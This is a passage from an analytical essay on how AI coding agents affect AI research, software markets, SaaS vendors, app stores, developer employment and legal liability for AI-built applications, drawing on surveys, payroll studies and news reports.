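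Writing the code is different from leading the work. If a researcher decides on an experiment, has Claude write 500 lines of code for it and then works out what the results mean, Claude has written all the code but led none of the work. When Claude traced the crashing training jobs to a single setting, it led most of the work, though the fix may have been only one line long. So we can't subtract 26 from 90 and call the difference "judgement". The gap does suggest that Anthropic has automated writing code much further than the research the code is for.

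The last figure in the table is from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which reports that Anthropic found its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. By the formula from the discussion of Brooks, if AI makes the tasks it helps with ten times as fast and the research as a whole is still less than twice as fast, then more than 44% of the original time went on things that AI hasn't sped up. People spend some of that time deciding what to try. Some is probably spent waiting for experiments to run on the company's limited supply of computers, and better code shortens that wait only a little.

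An outside assessment has not removed the uncertainty. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what it meant.

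#### Perspiration and judgement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* responds to the objection that people still choose the direction. It argues that big new ideas in AI come years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. If so, automating that work would automate much of AI progress, even if people still chose the direction.

In one of its examples, Claude Mythos Preview made the code for training a small model run about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week, and the agents closed 97% of it for about $18,000. But the agents used 800 hours, roughly ten times as many as the researchers, and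 their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

In both cases, people had chosen the problem and supplied a score that showed immediately whether an idea had worked. These conditions suit AI very well, as did having the old version of Bun to compare with. Anthropic also tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another model, which also had the rest of the session, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model's suggestion won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement is encouraging, but the 64% overstates how often the model would beat a researcher in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice was poor.

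If the research does become fully automatic, it might lead to ways of learning from much less data, which would help with every skill that is hard to practise. But an automated laboratory would still need some way to tell whether a new model has better product judgement. Carers take months to decide whether an app is worth keeping, and faster research won't shorten that time. I expect abilities that can be measured quickly and easily to arrive first by this route too, and the others to follow after a delay that nobody can estimate well.

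### Whether a general system could fail the test

A person or system may also be generally capable without being able to build applications. A competent lawyer, for example, can do demanding intellectual work without knowing how to code. Such an AI is mostly hypothetical, because coding is among the things AI does best. A more realistic possibility is a system that can program as well as any professional but fails when given only a one-sentence description.

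An AI could fail because the one-sentence description leaves out facts that only the client knows, such as how a particular bank stores its passwords. An excellent human developer working from the same sentence, without speaking to anyone, would also build the wrong thing quite often.

A system could also fail because the test requires more than professional ability. A finished application for a large organization usually takes designers, programmers, testers, security specialists and people who know the business, who catch one another's mistakes. A system that matched a competent professional in each role might still fail a test that requires success in every role at once.

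Finally, a company may restrict access to its system's full capability. According to Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2, the model has safeguards that send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. A virus laboratory that asked for software to plan its experiments might therefore get a worse application than a florist would, even though the stronger model could have built a good one.

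Failure would be stronger evidence if the system had the same time and budget as a development team, could question the client for as long as the team would, and had to revise the product after people had used it. If it still did much worse than the team on ordinary business software, it would be hard to argue that it could do most intellectual work at a professional level.

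## What cheap applications do to the software market

AI can change what people pay for software if it is cheaper than the alternative for some of the things they buy, even if it isn't generally capable and can't pass the test with 300 sentences. Lower building costs should lead people to build more software. Sellers would then face cheaper rivals, and some of their customers would build their own software instead of buying it. Whatever didn't get cheaper, such as earning a good reputation or getting customers' attention, would make up a larger share of the cost of a successful product.

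### How much more software, and how much money

How many more applications customers buy as prices fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity *ε* is the same at every price, cutting the price to a tenth multiplies the quantity by 10^*ε* and total spending by 10^*ε* / 10.

| Elasticity | Quantity bought | Total spending |
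|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 3.2 times as much | About 32% of what it was |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | About 32 times as much | About 3.2 times what it was |

Payroll software is probably near the top of the table, since a company needs only one payroll system however cheap it gets. Small custom tools may be near the bottom. A school that wouldn't pay $20,000 for a program to plan its sports day might want a dozen small programs for different tasks at $20 each.

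As with Brooks's limit on how much a tool can speed up a project, though, making the coding ten times cheaper doesn't do the same for the whole product. If coding is 30% of the cost, the product still costs

0.7 + 0.3/10 = 0.73

of what it did. If the price falls to 73%, an elasticity of 1.5 gives about 60% more software, not 32 times as much. The tenfold case is more realistic for people who build for themselves, because they don't pay for advertising, sales staff or support.

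There don't seem to be good published estimates of either number for applications. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closest. It followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised the number of code changes by 40%. The total gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. The gains were much smaller for finished releases.

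Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily AI effort replaces human effort. At that value, if AI effort became ten times cheaper relative to human effort, developers would use only 10^0.25 ≈ 1.8 times as much of it per hour of human work. Each release still requires human work, which limits how much software is released. Agents have improved since the study appeared in May 2026, so substitution may be easier now.

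Software prices have so far risen, perhaps partly because vendors have added AI features, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026).

### More apps, about as many downloads

The number of new apps has clearly increased. Digital Trends' *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store* cites estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that new App Store releases peaked at about 890,000 in 2016 and fell to around 420,000 by 2022. They reached nearly 600,000 in 2025, up 30% from the year before, and about 560,000 in just the first half of 2026. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* gives 235,800 for the first quarter of 2026, which leaves about 324,000 for the second.

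Other estimates of the growth are lower. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* puts it at 24% for 2025. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* cites another data firm's figure of 60% for the first quarter of 2026, compared with Sensor Tower's 84% for the same quarter.

App downloads rose only 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*), while the number of new apps doubled. Unless new apps took many downloads from older ones, the average new app got about half as many downloads as one did a year earlier. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern in four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not.

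Some newcomers still do well. Digital Trends describes a Chicago engineer whose first app took seven weeks and got 1,300 downloads. His second took about a week and got 20,000, and he now plans to quit his job. Download counts also understate the value of apps that people make for themselves. If three siblings make an app to share their mother's care, it can do what they need with at most three downloads.

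#### Apple's rules

Apple reviews every app before release. At its June 2026 developer conference, it said it was receiving more than 1,000 an hour (Burkhardt, 2026, *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*). *Stotine tisuća novih aplikacija stižu na App Store*, a Croatian article tportal published in the spring, reports more than 200,000 submissions a week. Only about 18,000 new apps a week came out in the first quarter, so most submissions must be updates, repeated attempts or apps that Apple rejected.

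Small (2026), in *App Store Submissions Have Surged 84%*, reports that approval now takes up to 30 days instead of one. Apple replies that it processes 90% of submissions within 48 hours. Both could be true, because the long waits could be among the other 10%, which would be more than 20,000 submissions a week.

Apple has no rule against vibe coding, but it forbids apps to download code that changes their functions after review. This is a problem for app builders that run the software they generate inside themselves. Apple has removed or blocked some of these tools, including Replit and one called Anything. It makes a narrow exception for apps that teach programming, provided users can see and edit all the code. After the June conference, Apple revised its guidelines to discourage repetitive apps of little value, according to Business Standard.

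Users have started to filter apps too. The moderators of a Reddit forum for iPhone apps now send any app without a track record to a separate thread. Store reviews, public code or a recognized developer count as a track record. A long record of good reviews still takes years to build, even if an agent made the app in an hour.

### What has happened to SaaS companies

Shares in companies that rent out software have fallen. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, was down 27% for 2026 by 2 December and fell nearly 10% more that evening, according to AskTraders' *Salesforce Beats Q3 Estimates but Stock Plunges After Hours*. ServiceNow, whose software handles companies' internal requests, was down about 43% for the year by late November.

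Their sales, however, were still growing. Salesforce had just announced record quarterly revenue of $11.6 billion, up 13%, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). That included $470 million from Informatica, a company it had bought, without which growth was about 9%. ServiceNow's revenue rose 20.5%, according to Asianet Newsable's *ServiceNow, Fortinet Results Dent SaaS Sentiment*.

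A share price reflects many years of expected profits, whereas this quarter's revenue comes largely from contracts that customers signed earlier. If all customers have three-year contracts, a third of which expire each year, and one in ten customers whose contracts expire doesn't renew, revenue falls by about 3% in the first year. Salesforce's revenue is therefore weak evidence about what its customers will do in 2028. Salesforce reported $33.6 billion of contracted revenue for the next 12 months, up 14%, but expects this measure to grow more slowly next quarter. Part of the slowdown is an accounting effect, as Informatica drops out of the comparison.

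Share prices are a poor guide for other reasons too. On 17 November, Salesforce shares fell more than 9%, although the company had announced nothing. *Salesforce Aktie* (2026), a German article, reports that some market commentators said a series of technology failures had made investors worry that software companies were exposed to misuse of AI. Others thought fund managers were selling software shares to make room for Anthropic's.

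Both stem from the fear that AI agents will take over work for which companies now buy many licences. This threat is separate from the threat that customers will build their own software. If an AI answers most of a company's support requests and the support team shrinks from ten people to two, the company needs two licences instead of ten, even if it builds no software itself.

That shift isn't visible in spending yet. Kharazian, lead economist at the business-spending company Ramp, used its data to examine contracts with more than 200 vendors in *The death of SaaS has been greatly exaggerated*. Per-user licences made up 65 to 75% of spending and usage-based charges 4 to 6%, with little change in 12 months. Vendors are preparing for the shift anyway. Salesforce now charges for agents that serve a whole organization by the amount of work they do, according to MarketBeat's *What Salesforce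 (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*.

Small, narrow products seem to be having a harder time. MarTech cites an industry report that found a 35% yearly decline in renewals of single-function marketing tools at mid-sized firms. Software buyers interviewed for YipitData's *AI Early Adopter Series* mostly said they were keeping what they had but hesitating to add more, and checking first whether AI could do the job. This hesitation would slow vendors' growth before they lost existing customers.

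### Building instead of buying

Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, doubted that AI would kill SaaS until he replaced a product himself. In *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code*, he describes how he dropped Shoutout, a $120-a-year service that displayed readers' praise on his website. He logged in about once a year, and when he wanted an invoice, the billing page was broken. He asked OpenAI's Codex to move the quotes into his site's own code, which took 20 minutes and left the page looking the same. He had already left Shoutout when its support staff sent him a working link, two hours after their first reply.

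Orosz replaced only the features of Shoutout that he used. He estimates that the full service has at least ten times as many features as his replacement, including logins, billing and imports from ten platforms. He also knew enough to tell Codex to keep the quotes in a separate file, and to choose a different approach when it got the page layout wrong. To add a quote now, he has to ask an agent and check the result, which he thinks might put off someone who isn't a developer.

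Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, set out the comparison for a single task over a fixed period. Building makes sense when

build + check + move data + hosting + upkeep + expected cost of failures < subscription + integration + administration + cost of being locked in,

after an adjustment for things that are hard to price, such as trust and convenience. If Orosz's time is worth $100 an hour, the build cost him about $33, which he recovers in less than four months. But an hour of upkeep a year would reduce his annual saving from $120 to $20, and 72 minutes would wipe it out. For cheap subscriptions, upkeep decides the matter, and a faster agent saves money only if it also makes upkeep faster.

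Surveys suggest that many organizations have made this choice at least once:

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | 32% said their organization had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build it with coding agents |
| Retool, late 2025 | 817 of its customers and other builders | 35% of teams had replaced at least one SaaS tool |
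| Stack Overflow, 2026 | 13,338 developers who build software in-house | 18.6% were replacing paid vendors |

The first and third figures come from Malo and colleagues, and the second comes from Retool (2026). Retool sells a platform for building internal tools, so its sample leans towards people who build. None of the surveys recorded how much money was involved or whether the replacements lasted. They also provide little evidence about one-sentence requests. In Retool's *The build vs. buy shift*, only 31% of those who had shipped software were building complete apps by prompting, while 72% used AI for pieces of larger projects.

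Forrester's *When Code Is Free, What's Left To Sell?* describes a 70-person electronics business that has gone much further and is replacing all its SaaS products with AI-built systems, including those for accounts, personnel, customer records and the helpdesk. The man behind the project never reads the code. He saves tens of thousands of dollars a month, but values speed more, because each system follows the way his company works. The case is impressive, but the real test will come when something goes wrong in the accounts, since nobody on the staff has ever looked at how the system works.

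National figures don't show a general move away from buying software. Malo and colleagues report that in-house software, which companies build for their own use, fell from 14.0% of US software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. But statisticians value in-house software by what its developers earn, so measured investment would not change if the same staff built three times as much with agents.

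A copy of a famous product is not necessarily a substitute for it. In autumn 2026 an open-source project called Craft set out to recreate 12 famous products, including Photoshop, Word and Excel, and within 12 days it had 2.6 million lines of code. According to the project's own plans, the typical application was 50% ready for real work.

### What a subscription pays for besides code

Payroll makes a good example because most of its value lies outside the program. A small company that pays for a payroll service gets:

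- upkeep: someone changes the tax rates in January and fixes the program when the bank alters its file format;
- compliance: holiday pay and payslips follow the law in each country where the company has staff;
- data: past records are there when a former employee asks about 2022;
- integration: payments go to the bank and reports to the tax office without anyone retyping them;
- someone to blame: if the payslips are wrong, a vendor has to put them right, though many contracts limit what it must pay in compensation.

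A vendor spreads these costs across its customers. If following payroll law costs $2 million a year and the service has 10,000 customers, each pays $200 a year. A company that builds its own program has to follow the same law without other customers to share the cost. Brikman (2026), in *What you can't vibe code*, argues that such programs lack maturity and maintenance, which matter most where errors are very expensive, as in finance, security and data storage.

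Agents will probably also take over some of this work. An agent could read the new tax tables every January and update the program for a few dollars. But the vendor has thousands of customers who complain when a payslip is wrong, so it finds mistakes that one company without a payroll expert might miss for years. The security faults common in AI-built applications also make it riskier for a company to rely on its own program.

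Shoutout provided almost none of these things. The business was sold twice in four years, and the only change Orosz noticed was that the billing stopped working. The easiest subscriptions to replace are those where customers now pay only to keep using finished code.

### Three predictions

Forrester's *AppGen Is Here* predicts that generated applications will become the norm in four to six years, and that companies will generate software for a purpose, use it and throw it away. One example is an app for a process that lasts two weeks. Building such an app costs only around $22, but if 20 employees each spend 15 minutes learning to use it, at $40 an hour, their time costs $200, about nine times as much. Disposable software therefore suits one person with a brief task better than it suits a team. It also suits tasks whose data nobody will need later.

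A second possibility is a long tail, meaning a huge number of small tools with few users each. The Stack Overflow survey fits this possibility best. Of the developers who build in-house, 77% write small scripts and 63% make internal tools for their team, while far fewer are replacing a vendor. Most of these tools probably do jobs that nobody would have bought software for, so they could multiply without costing vendors much.

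The third prediction is that incumbents get stronger. When anyone can make an app, a known name gives customers an easy way to choose. Established vendors also hold their customers' data already. IDC (2026) found that most organizations use ready-made AI agents wherever they can instead of building their own. Established companies also have experience with publishing apps, which involves certificates, privacy policies, questionnaires and reviewers. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes this process as slow, bureaucratic and resistant to automation.

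These outcomes can coexist in different parts of the market, but they would leave different traces:

| What to watch | Made on demand and discarded | Long tail of custom tools | Stronger incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life of a typical new application | Days or weeks | Years, with regular changes | Short, because few get users |
| Where the money goes | AI models and computing | AI models, hosting and upkeep | Subscriptions, at steady or higher prices |
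| Renewals of narrow tools | Fall sharply | Fall somewhat | Hold up, or move to bigger vendors' bundles |
| Renewals of large systems | Fall later | Hold up | Hold up or rise |

The number of new apps can't distinguish between the three possibilities, because it rises in all of them. The most useful evidence would come from tracking what particular customers cancelled, what they built instead, and whether they were still using it a year later. Malo and colleagues propose two checks. By 2028, the share of in-house builders who are replacing vendors should have risen above 18.6%. By 2031, the most exposed vendors should be losing users or cutting prices compared with less exposed ones. If agents keep improving and neither happens, customers were paying mostly for something other than code.

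The evidence so far favours incumbents for large systems and custom tools for small jobs. Single-function products like Shoutout look the most vulnerable, and there is little sign yet of widespread disposable software. But habits can change quickly once an alternative is good enough. Programmers posted about 113,000 questions a month on the help site Stack Overflow in 2022 and 986 in September 2026, although the decline had begun before ChatGPT.

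### Why the economy may not show it soon

AI's most visible effect on the US economy comes from building data centres. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) that the construction boom has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Both figures measure extra spending. He also sees signs that AI has made workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large".

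Views differ on whether AI's productivity gains have begun. One economist thinks they started to arrive in 2025, according to *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026). Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in US productivity growth is mostly due to causes that predate generative AI. In the Chinese news report *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD points out that growth slowed again in 2026.

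The theory of the productivity J-curve predicts a delay. When a major technology arrives, companies first spend time and money on training and reorganizing, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. In the same report, Furman divides companies into three groups. Some have people working out how to use AI but no results yet, so their productivity has fallen. Most hardly use it. Perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and gained a lot. He expects US productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, a big change by historical standards but far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

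Software can be slow to show up in economic statistics for other reasons too. An app that nobody downloads adds nothing to output. An app that a family makes for itself may be very useful, but the statistics include only the few dollars the family paid for the AI.

Even a successful replacement can leave total economic output unchanged at first. Suppose a company cancels a $12,000 subscription and builds an equally good tool for $500. The company saves $11,500 and the vendor loses $12,000 in revenue, but the same work gets done. Output rises only when the people and money this frees up go into making something else, which can take years.

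## Jobs, access and responsibility

In December 2025, the web developer Nolan Lawson wanted a small app to hold his wife's travel plans. He first gave her Bolt, a tool that builds applications in the browser, so she could make it herself. She knew some HTML and CSS, the languages of web pages, but Bolt kept getting stuck in a loop of errors, and none of her prompts fixed it. *An experiment in vibe coding* (Lawson, 2025) describes how he took over, moved the project to Claude Code and finished it in about five hours without editing any code himself.

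His contribution was diagnosing problems. He could tell the agent that a fault was on the server, or that it needed a screenshot to see why a page looked wrong. When typing in the app was slow, he copied measurements from the browser's developer tools into the chat until the agent identified the cause. His wife could see that something was broken but didn't have the vocabulary to say what.

In August 2026 a Business Insider reporter, Kelsey Vlamis, got much further alone. According to News Anyway, she used her $20-a-month ChatGPT plan to run a prompt that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted online. In just under ten minutes she had the code for a website where friends could plan a trip. ChatGPT then explained how to open her computer's command line, install what she needed and put the site on a hosting service. In less than two hours, her friends could log in with an access code,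 compare budgets, vote on a destination and choose dates. ChatGPT later made several small changes she asked for, all correctly, in 14 minutes.

Models improved a lot in the eight months between the trials, and Lawson's wife might well succeed with the newer tools. But the projects weren't equally hard, and Vlamis's prompt came from the head of the company that makes the tool. She also couldn't easily check whether the access code protected her friends' budgets.

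### Who builds, and who keeps using the result

Good figures on builders who can't program are scarce. Lovable said in November 2025 that it had nearly 8 million users starting about 100,000 projects a day, but those figures include professional developers and projects abandoned within minutes. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions found successful users in every major occupation, though people who install a coding agent are not typical of their professions.

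Nobody seems to have published how many of these applications are still in use after, say, six months. The typical project in Deng and colleagues' security study stopped changing after about eight days, which might mean that people gave up, or that they were satisfied and used the application as it was.

Many people may never try to build an application this way. The writer Jasmin Sun, quoted in News Anyway, thinks most people's problems aren't the kind that software solves, and that most people wouldn't notice if they were. In her view, the tools' limits are rarely the obstacle. *Software as Content* (2026) similarly argues that app builders mainly reach users who already think in terms of software. Someone who has never considered that a program could handle a rota, for example, won't ask for one.

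### Fewer hours, more applications, different work

AI reduces the programming work each application needs, but cheaper applications may lead customers to order more of them. Suppose an application used to take 400 hours, with 300 spent writing and debugging code and 100 spent working out what the client wants and reviewing the result. If agents cut the coding time to 30 hours but the other work grows to 120 because there is more unfamiliar code to review, the application now takes 150 hours. Customers would then have to order about 2.7 times as many applications to keep the same number of programmers busy. Whether they would order that many depends on how much demand rises as prices fall.

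Even if total employment stayed the same, the work would change. Out of every 400 hours, programmers would spend 80 writing code instead of 300, and 320 specifying and reviewing instead of 100. If beginners mostly write code and experienced people mostly specify and review, beginners would lose work.

AI tools haven't always saved time. Malo and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which the tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. Use has grown quickly since then. On GitHub, agents took part in one in three proposed code changes in October 2026, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier, according to Expansión's *Hay más empleos para programadores, pero la IA complica el camino* (2026).

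Official US projections follow the same division of labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes computer programmers, who write code to other people's specifications, from software developers, who design systems. It expects the number of programmers to fall by 7% between 2025 and 2035, partly because of automation, as International Business Times Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* reports. Expansión reports a projected 10% rise in the number of developers, from about 1.72 million to 1.89 million.

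### What has happened to young developers

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) sorted occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the others, after adjusting for changes at each employer, while experienced workers' employment held steady.

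A simpler measure in the newest revision stood at 19% in June 2026, up from 15% a year earlier (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*). That doesn't mean that 19% of young people in exposed occupations lost their jobs. Since November 2022, their employment had fallen by 11%, while employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, and

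0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81.

Growth elsewhere therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap. Most of the adjustment came from employers hiring fewer young people, and there is little sign that they dismissed more of them.

According to Stanford's AI Index, as summarized in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6 to 12%. Some news reports date the fall from 2024, which would make it much faster. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which uses the same payroll source, also shows large declines for the youngest developers, modest ones for those slightly older and growth for the rest.

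Advertisements for software jobs have begun to recover, mostly for people with experience. International Business Times Australia reports that the job site Indeed's index of US software postings reached 78 in October 2026, up from a low of 61 in May 2025 but still below its 2022 peak of 234. According to Expansión, jobs for experienced developers accounted for 71% of the increase in postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%.

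Anthropic's hiring is an extreme case. Feng reports that juniors' share of its new technical staff has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025. The company acknowledges that it isn't representative.

#### Whether AI is the cause

Critics have proposed higher interest rates, overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and remote work as rival explanations (Fortune, 2026). Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, blames a job market with little hiring or firing, which is always hardest on first-time job seekers. But a general hiring freeze should hurt young people in every occupation, and their employment grew by 10% in the less exposed ones.

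Interest rates aren't a very good explanation either. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. They also split occupations into a more rate-sensitive half and a less rate-sensitive half, and young workers in the most exposed jobs did worse than average in both. The gap has kept growing long after rates peaked.

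Pandemic overhiring is harder to rule out for software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the general pattern when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so it also appears in AI-exposed work outside software. But that doesn't explain the steep fall among young developers, which the researchers themselves attribute to several factors.

The timing points to a mixture of causes. Feng describes a study of 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and US unemployment data, led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, in which prospects in exposed occupations began to worsen in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. With the strictest controls, the decline in the ADP data becomes statistically significant only in 2024. An effect of AI would more plausibly have started later, because the models of 2022 could do little of a junior developer's job.

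Other studies disagree about how large the effect is and whether there is one. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study of US companies in which those that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring, a Danish study in which AI wasn't the main reason for falling employment among young workers, and a US household survey with no clear pattern. The gap in the ADP data is larger than in national surveys and shrinks when the researchers account for education. AI has most likely reduced junior hiring in software since about 2024, on top of a slump that had other causes, but nobody can say how much of the 20% is due to AI.

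Layoff announcements are a weaker guide. US employers blamed AI for 121,401 planned job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, about a fifth of the total, according to International Business Times Australia. The count covers all industries and relies on the reasons employers gave. The monthly figure fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October while the models kept improving, so it probably depends a good deal on what employers find convenient to say.

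#### Where senior developers will come from

Experienced developers were once beginners who wrote simple code and had it corrected. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* describes two threats to this path: companies hire fewer beginners, and those they hire may learn less because AI writes the simple code for them. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) examines the same problem through the experiences of junior and senior engineers.

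The ADP researchers have also found that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. If beginners can't get that practice, the supply of experienced workers will eventually shrink. Each company can avoid the cost of training by hiring people trained elsewhere, so none has much reason to train beginners on its own. The shortage will matter less if AI can also do senior work by the time today's missing beginners would have become senior.

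### Product managers and designers

There is much less evidence about the other people who make software. Product managers decide what a team should build, and designers decide how the product looks and how people use it. Vlamis did a little of both jobs when she asked for a way to delete comments and had the access-code box moved up the page.

AI tools now produce a simple design along with the code. Lawson's app looked like "every other website on the internet", which was fine for one user. A company that wants to look different still needs a designer, and Epoch AI's designer made a clearer chart than the best model did. Product managers should be safer for as long as judgement remains hard to train into models, but those who mainly write tickets for programmers are about as exposed as the programmers who mainly carry them out. Tom Blomfield, a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator,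 said in Michigan Public's *AI-enabled 'vibe coding' lets anyone write software* (2025) that he expected AI project managers and AI designers to follow AI coders.

#### One job instead of three

One prediction is that coding, design and product management will merge into a single job, held by someone who understands the customers and directs AI agents. Claude Code users already work somewhat like this, since they mostly decide what to do and let Claude decide how to do it.

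People who have never worked in the software industry could also take the merged job. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised an agent writing scientific software. The program passed its numerical tests, but the physicist noticed that one of its calculations was physically invalid. A programmer who knew no physics would probably have accepted it.

Lawson's app is evidence on both sides. He and the agent did the work of a small team, but in 2025 the app still depended on his wife's knowledge of what a traveller needs and on his debugging. Better agents reduce the need for debugging before they reduce the need for that knowledge. In a hospital or a bank, someone doing the merged job would have to know the field, the law, the users and enough about security to ask the right questions. Few people know all that, so large organizations will probably keep specialists for longer than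 small ones.

#### One founder instead of a firm

The other prediction is that very small teams, or single founders, will replace companies. Altman, whose company sells the tools these founders use, calls this the revenge of the "idea guy", the would-be entrepreneur with an idea but no technical skill. He told Axios that he used to find such people ridiculous but now sees a whole generation trying out ideas faster than ever before (*Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"*, 2026).

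Blomfield, who can code, used AI to build a recipe website of about 30,000 lines in roughly 100 hours. He guessed that it would have taken him a year without AI, which would make him about 20 times as fast with it. *Software as Content* cites another Y Combinator partner, who said that AI had written 95% of the code at a quarter of the start-ups in the winter 2025 group. That figure doesn't show whether the companies needed fewer people.

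Fortune (2025) reported a Silicon Valley chief executive's claim that 10 engineers can now do the work of 100. Even if that's true, a software company with 300 employees, 100 of them engineers, would still need 210 people, because the other 200 sell the product, answer customers, handle contracts and do the accounts. For a single founder to replace that company, AI would have to do most of their work too. In Andon Labs' test, where AI tried to do this kind of work, all 15 businesses lost money in their first three days.

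The payroll figures can't yet show whether single founders are replacing firms. The Stanford dashboard includes only companies with five years of ADP records, so it leaves out a company that one person founded in 2025. If single founders were replacing firms, we should see many more new companies that earn substantial revenue and still have no employees after several years.

### Who answers for the damage

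If the café's loyalty app has an open database, as Moltbook's did, a stranger could copy the customers' names and phone numbers. If the app also lists ingredients and the agent has mixed up two cakes, a customer with a nut allergy could trust the list and end up in hospital.

In the EU, the leak comes under the General Data Protection Regulation. The café decides what data the app collects and why, so it has to protect that data. The regulation has no exception for owners who didn't know that a database needs access rules. A regulator can fine the café, and customers can claim compensation. The company that stores the data also has security duties. Purely household activities are exempt, so the siblings who share their mother's care would probably be outside the rules if they kept their app within the family.

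The nut allergy comes under product liability. A new EU directive treats software as a product, including software that a business gives away. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured customer has to prove that the app was defective and caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless. A business that has a product made and puts its own name on it counts as the manufacturer, and the café seems to fit that description. It is less clear whether the customer could also sue the company behind the app builder.

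The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a business whose security is unfairly poor or worse than it promised. Every state requires businesses to report some breaches, but usually only if they involve sensitive details such as Social Security or card numbers, so a leak of names and phone numbers may have no legal consequence. Injured customers rely on state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a teenager's death go ahead against the maker of a chatbot app.

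Toolmakers' terms leave most of the risk with the builder, and Lovable has publicly taken the same position. Apple requires developers to accept that they, not Apple, will handle users' product liability claims. OpenAI's US consumer terms have capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the previous 12 months' fees, which is $240 for someone on a $20-a-month plan. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend business customers against some copyright claims, but that wouldn't help the café with a leak. These terms bind only the people who accepted them, so an injured customer can still sue the toolmaker if the law allows it.

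Economists who study law often argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The toolmaker is surely the one who can do that for the database. If the owners of the nearly 25,000 Lovable databases that strangers could read each paid an expert $100 to check theirs, the total would be about $2.5 million, whereas Lovable could change a default once for everybody. The café can most cheaply prevent harm from the cakes, since nobody else knows what is in them. Current rules put both risks mainly on the café, which can do little about the database except choose a better tool.

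### Software for a handful of people

A company that needs thousands of subscribers can't serve a user whose wishes nobody shares. Lawson's wife tried two commercial travel apps and gave up on them because of bugs, missing features and advertising. Her own app only has to suit her, so it can leave out most of what those apps contain, and its code is small enough for an agent to repair easily.

*Vibe coding personal apps in mid-2026* (2026) describes a music player whose author wanted to sort albums into folders, which Spotify doesn't allow. The author published the code but wasn't proud enough of it to call it a release. The collection of apps it belongs to can keep all its data in the user's browser, so it doesn't need the kind of central database that many AI-built applications leave unsecured.

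These builders tend to be people who were already comfortable with technology. Techdirt's *How I Built A Task Management Tool For Almost Nothing* is by someone who had no coding skills but had strong opinions about productivity software and the patience to keep prompting. Groups with less time or confidence, such as the carers in the earlier example, may depend on one member who likes making things, and on that person staying interested.

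### Deception needs less than an honest product does

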